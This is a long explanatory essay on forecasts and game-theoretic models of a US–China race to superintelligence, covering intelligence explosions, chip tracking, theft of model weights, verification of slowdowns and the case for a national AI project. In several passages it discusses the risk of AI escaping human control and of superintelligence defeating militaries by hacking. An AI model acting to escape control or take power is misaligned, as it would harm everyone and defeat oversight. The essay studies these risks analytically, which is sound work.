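# How forecasts of superhuman AI model national rivalry, military AI and the choice to slow down

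## What the forecasts describe and the choice they share

Forecasts of superhuman AI describe how the world might change as AI systems overtake human experts, first at some kinds of work and then at nearly all of it. A small group of these forecasts, most published since 2024, is mainly about states. They cover why the United States and China might race to build such systems, how the systems would affect military power, and when a government would agree to slow down. Some concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Most go further and consider superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

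The forecasts differ in many ways, but the same decision recurs in them. A leading project has an AI that could greatly speed up its own research. Its developers can't tell whether they would stay in control of the result, and a rival is some months behind. The project, or the government behind it, can press on or accept a slowdown. A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the pace of frontier development (the training of the most capable AI systems of the day), made either alone or by agreement with the rival. A complete halt is the extreme case.

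### Predictions, recommendations, arguments and games

A scenario forecast is a story about the future, with dates, actors, numbers and events that lead to one another. The method predates the current worry about AI. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), Herman Kahn pioneered it in the 1960s at RAND, an American defence think tank, and the oil company Shell used it to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Writers on AI now use such stories for quite different purposes, which are easy to confuse.

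In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, until the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. *AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it does not recommend anything. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, though their median dates were somewhat later.

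*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation written as a future history in which American and Chinese leaders strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo published it in July 2026 through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they stand behind their description of what would happen if governments did. The paper therefore contains a proposal and a conditional prediction, and a reader can accept either without the other.

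Strategy arguments have little or no storyline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue for deterrence, with each power ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, complains that such abstract plans are hard to assess because nobody has worked through their tradeoffs in even one concrete world. Larsen is promoting a competing plan, but the complaint still seems fair. However, an argument that fits many futures is also weakened less when one of them fails to happen.

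In role-playing exercises, people act as governments and companies and respond to one another's moves, so no single author decides what happens next. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri wrote up 43 games of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, which facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

These bodies of work are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of titles suggests. Kokotajlo's team drew on about 25 of its own tabletop exercises when writing *AI 2027*, and several of its members went on to write *AI 2040*.

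### Why a lead of months could matter

In most industries, a six-month lead over a competitor gives a company a modest advantage. In the forecasts, it gives an AI company a larger one because AI takes over the research that improves AI. In this process, called an intelligence explosion, a company trains a system that is good at AI research and runs many copies of it. The copies find better training methods, which the company uses to train an even better researcher, so each improvement speeds up the next.

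Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a similar figure by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, nominally the labour of a million researchers. Even if the copies made the whole field only ten times faster, they note, a decade of development would fit into a year. Assuming only a tenfold speedup from that much labour leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks, such as experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is.

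Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier includes the time experiments take, but it covers only progress from better algorithms. The team attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. In *AI 2027* the multiplier is 4 once AI outperforms the best human programmers, 25 once it outperforms the best human AI researchers, and 2,000 at superintelligence.

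A project's lead is the time the second-placed project would need to reach the first one's present capability. Suppose the lead is three months and the front-runner's multiplier has reached 25. By the time the rival catches up to that point, the front-runner has made as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would in more than six years. The lead is still three months, but the gap in ability has become enormous. It might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority for one state (or one AI) to overpower all others.

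Most of the urgency disappears if the gains from automated research level off early, because the rival then catches up with a front-runner that has not got much further. *AI 2027* notes that a multiplier of 100 would bring researchers to the limits of a technique 100 times sooner, so five to ten years of remaining progress would run out in 18 to 37 days. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, discarded every scenario with an AI arms race but no automated AI research, because its researchers thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority without that acceleration.

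### Counting a rival's chips

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI. A state's strength would depend on how good its AI systems are and how many copies it can run, and compute affects both. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium in the nuclear age because both are physical inputs that states can track and withhold.

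Analysts can partly measure a country's AI capacity by estimating how many chips its factories make and how many it imports, and satellite images can show very large data centres under construction. In *AI 2027*, China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind the frontier. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because chips and data centres can be tracked in these ways. Hiding one would become easier, it adds, if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or to do it with far less compute.

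Software is the part that can't be counted. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies it gets the product of the whole training run. The theft may leave nothing visible to a satellite. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the events they saw most often in *Intelligence Rising*. A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, so compute limits what they can do with it.

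### Four quantities every forecast has to assume

Much of the disagreement between the forecasts comes down to four numbers that nobody knows.

One factor in the choice to slow down is the size of the lead. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and only a few months behind when OpenBrain must choose. A project with a year's lead could spend some of that time on safety and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead might lose first place if it paused even briefly.

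Even a long lead can vanish quickly if a rival steals or imitates what the leader has built. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Kritik Bakis, describes a disagreement among analysts about how fast rivals can catch up. Some expect rivals to copy each breakthrough soon after it appears, while others think catching up will get slower and costlier, which would give the first mover a lasting advantage. Analysts also disagree about whether China is trying to win at the frontier or mainly wants to deploy existing technology widely and reproduce American advances later.

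The forecasts also differ on the risk of losing control of the AI. Aschenbrenner regards control as an unsolved but solvable technical problem that could easily go wrong if rushed. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic and call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs fully automated AI research as fast as possible. They fear that officials afraid of losing a race would still accept a risk above 10%. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

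The last quantity is the value of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. One lets a state subdue others but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, while the other, a "strategic monopoly", overturns deterrence too. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability and also stopped nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating. If military gains came gradually, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, other states could keep rough parity.

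Much of Katzke and Futerman's case rests on the link between these last two. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers just as much if they lost control of it. A sudden leap in capability makes winning so valuable, but it is also when control is likely to be hardest. Anyone who rates the value of winning very high and the danger very low has to explain why the danger would not rise with the value.

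### Four pictures of rivalry

Writers on the subject borrow four standard ideas from international relations and game theory. The most general is the security dilemma, in which a state arms to make itself safer, its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are defensive and arms in response, and both end up less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, for example, that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that this talk could provoke Beijing into one. Because of the security dilemma, a slowdown reassures a rival only if the rival can see it and believes it is real.

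The other three are games, and two questions are enough to tell them apart. Would a state rather race or hold back if its rival holds back? Which would the state prefer if its rival races?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whether or not its rival races, although both would be better off if neither did. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones. Mutual limits would leave the minister's country in a solid position, but it would do best by accelerating while the rival keeps its word. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same structure by assuming that states care about relative strength. If a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, a state that pauses alone loses security. In this game, a promise alone gives neither state a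 reason to slow down, so a deal needs penalties or rewards large enough to make cheating unattractive.

In the stag hunt, or assurance game, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter goes for the stag only if he trusts the others to do the same. Similarly, each state would hold back on AI if its rival did, but race if its rival raced. Katzke and Futerman, who call this a trust dilemma, think it fits superintelligence because even the winner of a race would risk war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home. In this model, a slowdown lasts as long as each side is confident enough that the other is complying. The central problem is therefore verification, or how the parties check on each other, and the checks can be imperfect as long as they provide that confidence.

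In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A state in this position would race if its rival held back and hold back if its rival raced, because two reckless projects at once would be the worst outcome. Probably only the state that feared disaster more would slow down, so each state would have a reason to appear unafraid.

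The fourth pair of answers is to hold back whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Safe Harmony" and finds it where the harm from losing control far outweighs anything a state could win. Which game two governments are in therefore depends on what their leaders believe about the four quantities. If they believe the prize is large and the danger small, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they come to see the danger as greater, the same two states can be in a stag hunt, even though their weapons and chips haven't changed.

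### Coherent stories and probable ones

A scenario can test whether a chain of events is coherent. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. While drafting a scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. It then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, a gap that an abstract call for an agreement could have hidden. The team added a crash programme to develop the technology.

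A forecast written as a story cannot show how probable its chain of events is. Ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 35% chance of all happening. Yet detail makes a story more convincing, because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this bias and calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns planners that an initial estimate is more likely to distort later ones when they work from a single scenario.

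One remedy is to publish several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, including whether the American lead over China is under a year and whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It considered giving each storyline a likelihood but decided against it.

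## Mathematical models of a race between states

Game theorists have built mathematical models of the choice between racing and slowing down. These models omit nearly all the detail that makes a scenario vivid, but they show which assumption produces a race and how much it would have to change to stop the race. Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a paper about how much safety a developer would give up to finish first.

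### Cutting corners to finish first

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

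A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e to it, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be careful, but each extra precaution gives the laggard an opening. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

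s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader goes exactly to that limit. Its safety is D/e, or 1 if the lead D is at least e.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Undercutting the leader would be worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the laggard, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

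The formula supports the case for giving the front-runner a large lead, but halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead does. The paper recommends trying to reduce enmity through trust-building, shared technology and joint projects. The formula is also hard to apply to a real lead. A lead of 0.2 means the laggard must give up a fifth of the full range of precautions to draw level, and nobody knows how many months that is.

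### More rivals, more information and more luck

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill, and when it is large, skill dominates. The risk of disaster falls as µ rises or as enmity falls. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
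|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so disaster becomes likely when all the teams are weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from teams being nearly tied.

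The paper's main conclusion is that more information increases the danger, but there are exceptions in its formulas. With moderate enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as the table shows. With maximum enmity and µ = 4, two teams run a risk of 23% under public knowledge and 8% under private knowledge. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, but at e = 0.5 and µ = 4 under private knowledge, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

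In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is its lead in score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 1, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time. At m = 20, it wins 98% of the time, close to the certain win in the original model.

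Decisive races are usually more dangerous because giving up a little safety greatly improves a competitor's odds of winning. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, at which point a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Above that level, private knowledge is safer.

They illustrate this with the history of weapons programmes. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik, however, intensified competition because the Americans learned from it that they were close behind.

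These cases illustrate the model but barely test it, since the paper offers only one for each combination of information and gap. Its example of a secret race with a small gap is South Africa's nuclear programme, which seems an odd choice because South Africa was so far behind the superpowers. The account of the atomic bomb is more useful. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. As the estimates narrowed, the American government put far more money into speed and relatively less into safety. If AI follows that pattern, the race will get more dangerous as the goal gets clearer.

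### How a belief about risk changes the game

The teams in these models always race and choose only how carefully, but a government considering a slowdown must choose whether to race or slow down. An example with purely illustrative numbers shows how far the government's belief about the danger has to shift before the structure of the game changes.

Suppose two equally capable states each value their own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe win at 0.4, so e = 0.6. If both slow down or both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 0.7 to each on average. The risk of disaster is 0.05 if both slow down and 0.5 if both race. Each state's expected value is then 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 if both slow down and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 if both race.

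A state that races alone is sure to finish first. The value of doing so depends on the risk that it would run:

| Risk if one state races alone | Value to the racer | Value to the state that slows | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.36 | Chicken |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

At a risk of 0.25, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, racing is worth 0.75 and slowing 0.665; if the rival races, the values are 0.35 and 0.30. When the risk is above 0.335, for example at 0.40, racing alone is worth less than mutual slowing, so each state would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same.

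A slowdown is still difficult once the risk passes that threshold. At a risk of 0.40, a state needs to be about 63% confident that its rival will slow for slowing to be the better choice. At 0.34, just past the threshold, it needs to be about 95% confident. A government that sees just enough risk to prefer a deal would therefore demand very good verification.

### The Manhattan Trap

Whether an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on whether the weapon endangers its own builder. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives a nuclear example in which a bomb costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, so building is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gets the same result for AI by leaving shared catastrophe out of its measure of security. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival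 is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a prospective one, which may well be how some governments think.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant two premises held by people who want to race and ask what else would follow from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

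One consequence is a risk of war. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its deterrent, and so to its survival, and would have reason to attack before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike in the hope of avoiding full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

- The rival doesn't grasp what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the case for racing against it disappears.
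- The project stays secret, which they think is very unlikely at the scale required.
- The rival expects that it might win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Tighter security makes it harder for a rival to speed up its own project by stealing the leader's work, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack.

A project that avoids war still has to keep control of an AI that could defeat a superpower. If it does, the company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controls the AI would have the same advantage over its own country that the country had over the world. Even if a government raced to protect democracy, winning could end democracy in its own country.

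Katzke and Futerman put numbers on the resulting trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is even an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff values. Katzke and Futerman argue that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. In the illustrative game above, that gap stays fixed at 0.665 against 0.35, yet the required confidence moves from 63% to 95%, because it also depends on how tempting it is to race alone and how badly a state fares if it slows by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn readers to trust only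 the order of the payoffs in such tables. The order is enough to identify the game, but a negotiator would also need the sizes of the payoffs to work out how good the inspections must be.

A more basic objection is that the dangers of war, loss of control and domestic tyranny make mutual racing terrible without showing that the race is a stag hunt, since mutual racing can be just as terrible in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, racing alone must also be worse than mutual restraint. The three dangers do apply to a state that races alone, but Katzke and Futerman assert, without estimating them, that they are large enough to meet this condition.

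Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States didn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. For a treaty to make holding back the better choice, it would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%. They add that this chance depends on what the United States does, because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

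### Whether greater danger stops a race

The condition for a prisoner's dilemma is easiest to see in the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

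(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate the danger at less than 2.4 and in a stag hunt if they estimate it at more.

Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version of the game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Restraint can then last if it yields more than accelerating in the rounds before AGI. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the danger by 2. Restraint then has to yield at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least 2 more if the chance is 50%. A deal is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still looks distant. It's not obvious that restraint would yield more at all, since a country that accelerates would probably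 have better AI products to sell before AGI arrives.

In this model, both countries face the full danger, c, if either one races. A country whose rival is racing cannot reduce that danger by holding back, so it might as well race. Mutual racing is therefore stable however large c is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases its theory on a similar effect. It models a race that is already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy and the winner takes nearly everything. Because a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, the harm cancels out when a state compares moving first with waiting. In the model, greater danger deters neither side and widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race either.

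The risk of disaster cancels out of a state's choice only if slowing down is no safer than racing. In the illustrative game, suppose the risk is r whether one state races or both do. A state facing a racing rival then expects 0.7(1 − r) from racing and 0.4(1 − r) from slowing, so racing is better for every r below 1. But if a second racer makes disaster much more likely, because both now cut corners, the risk doesn't cancel and a state that fears disaster may slow down. An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumes that only the unsafe developer bears the risk, which gives that developer a much stronger reason to be careful.

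Tan proposes liability, which would penalize unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize, which would make it less urgent to be first. The liability would have to reach twice one player's loss from ruin. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so Tan relies on the threat of it to deter unsafe deployment. It's hard to see what court could impose it on a superpower. Sharing the prize looks more practical between states, and amounts to lowering e in the Armstrong model or A − B in RAND's.

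Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two rivals stop racing when the danger is high enough. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and "pacing" (keeping the frontier level with safety knowledge) can both be stable. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

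Suppose joint racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum development speed. Pacing would then raise profits by about 10% a year, and both firms would be better off pacing if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. This threshold counts only lost profits, so a player that cared about anyone else's survival would accept less risk. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but never rules out a race.

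Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh because the two models describe different kinds of race. In Tan's model, the race ends with one irreversible deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader can stop, see what the rival does and start again, and the leader's own progress raises the danger it faces. The leader might not have time to respond this way in an intelligence explosion that took weeks, but probably would in one that took years.

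The later model also reaches a different conclusion about information. In Armstrong's race, teams can use what they know only to compete, and knowing how strong a rival is may encourage them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh let players respond to what they see, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a player who cheats can build a larger lead before the rival reacts. A state that agrees to hold back therefore needs to know whether its rival has kept to the deal.

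### When one side is ahead

Several of these models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel and colleagues also allow one to be ahead, and define C as the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a full pause removes it, which is a generous assumption about pausing. In a winner-takes-all race between equals who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once C is above about 1.6. Once C is above about 8.9, pausing is the better choice even if the rival keeps racing.

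If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, then at C = 2 the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader's advantage makes it more careful, as in Armstrong's model, but here the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A laggard's behaviour also depends on hostility. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a wider gap lowers the danger between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Policies that widen the lead to improve safety may also increase hostility, and so could raise the danger instead. *The IAEA Solution* describes a gentler approach, a pact in which the laggard gives up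 one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### Divided governments, several winners and disputed risks

Abraham and colleagues assume that each country directs its companies, and Roussel and colleagues admit that the states in their model ignore elections and other domestic contests. If companies set the pace, there are more than two racers. In the table above, when e = 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. A government could reduce the danger by merging or restraining its own developers before it negotiated with anyone abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though most of them surely lacked the compute to compete at the frontier. Leaders'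 interests may also differ from their country's. If superintelligence would let a ruler dominate domestic opponents, as Katzke and Futerman fear, winning the race is worth more to the ruler than to the state.

The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. If a rival can quickly steal or copy the leader's work, A − B shrinks in the RAND inequality and states have less reason to race. Abraham and colleagues note that arriving second might even be better. But any rival that keeps going after losing can still cause a disaster, even if the winner was careful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk of disaster depend on the loser's precautions too, both sides invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

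The least realistic assumption is that both sides know the risk and agree on it. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A government can't determine from such answers whether the risk is 0.25 or 0.40, a difference that changes the illustrative game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

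Governments could also read the same evidence differently. Suppose one believes that a lone racer runs a risk of 0.40 and the other believes 0.25. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist would slow down if the optimist did too, but it expects the optimist to race, and it values racing in response at 0.35 and slowing alone at 0.24. Both therefore race. In this game, an alarming accident would make a slowdown possible only if it frightened both governments enough and each could tell that the other was frightened too.

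## Situational Awareness: the case for keeping a large American lead

The game models differ on whether a wide lead makes a race safer. The best-known argument that it does is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. Later forecasts share much of its plot.

*Situational Awareness* argues that an intelligence explosion would produce huge numbers of superintelligent AI scientists. They would do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a country one or two years ahead could overpower the rest. China could erase an American lead by stealing the AI software. Aschenbrenner thinks only the US government could prevent this theft, and he expects it to take charge of the whole AI effort.

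### Turning years of lead into decades of weapons

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military progress of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to nuclear missiles and stealth aircraft, happening in less than a decade, or more than ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would put the front-runner at least 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons, about the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991.

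Iraq then had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally need three to five times as many troops against such defences, but the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided weapons, early stealth, better aircraft and reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

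Technology explains only part of this result. After the war, according to Jackson and Spitler's *The Future of AI in Warfare*, it became a common belief that advanced electronics had won it. More than five weeks of bombing had destroyed about a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured vehicles before the ground attack began. The bombing relied on technology too, but the open desert made its targets easier to find and gave Iraqi tanks little cover. Training also mattered. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology produced such lopsided losses only because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. US Marines who attacked in much older tanks also lost very few people.

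A competent army in better terrain would presumably have done better than Iraq's, even with the same equipment. The coalition had also owned and trained on most of its weapons for years. A state that invented 20 years' worth of weapons in two years would still have to build them and learn to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production enormously, so his analogy depends on an industrial explosion as well as a scientific one.

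Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent by locating submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage launchers and mass-producing interceptors. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, as a sign of what missile defence can already do. At that rate, three missiles would still get through, which could be enough to deter almost any government if they were nuclear.

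The Gulf War gives even less support to his further claim that a lead of months could be decisive. At ten years of progress per year, two months is worth less than two years of weapons research, and the gap between opposing armies' weapons is often bigger than that. He argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. The more advanced system might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone built a new weapon. That's possible, but we can't judge how likely it is from past wars.

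### How theft could erase the lead

Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of both model weights and algorithmic secrets, meaning the research findings that make training more efficient. He estimates that American secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger, while export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. He thinks it makes little sense to restrict chips at great expense and leave the more valuable secrets badly protected.

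He worries most that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. He thinks it would have the hardware. In 2024 he judged Chinese chips to be two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and he notes that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

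Some critics reply that stolen secrets are of little use without the practical experience of the people who discovered them. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already know how to carry out large training runs, and that a researcher could pass on the missing recipe in a one-hour call. Others object that strict security would slow American research. He says the country is better off moving at 90% of the current pace with its secrets kept than at full pace with everything stolen. But a single company that slows down by 10% may lose to its competitors, so he wants every company to accept the slowdown.

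He doubts that companies could keep out a determined state on their own. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar RAND finding that stopping well-resourced states may be impossible without government help.

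### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

In *IV. The Project*, the part of the series about government, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. (In December 2026, private companies still ran the leading American projects.) He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the least bad option. He expects the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government, and to work for the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised outright. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

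Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a precedent for a government that starts late and then moves very fast. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi initially received only $6,000 for his research. The full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to speed up in a similar way once AI does something frightening or officials discover that China has infiltrated an American laboratory.

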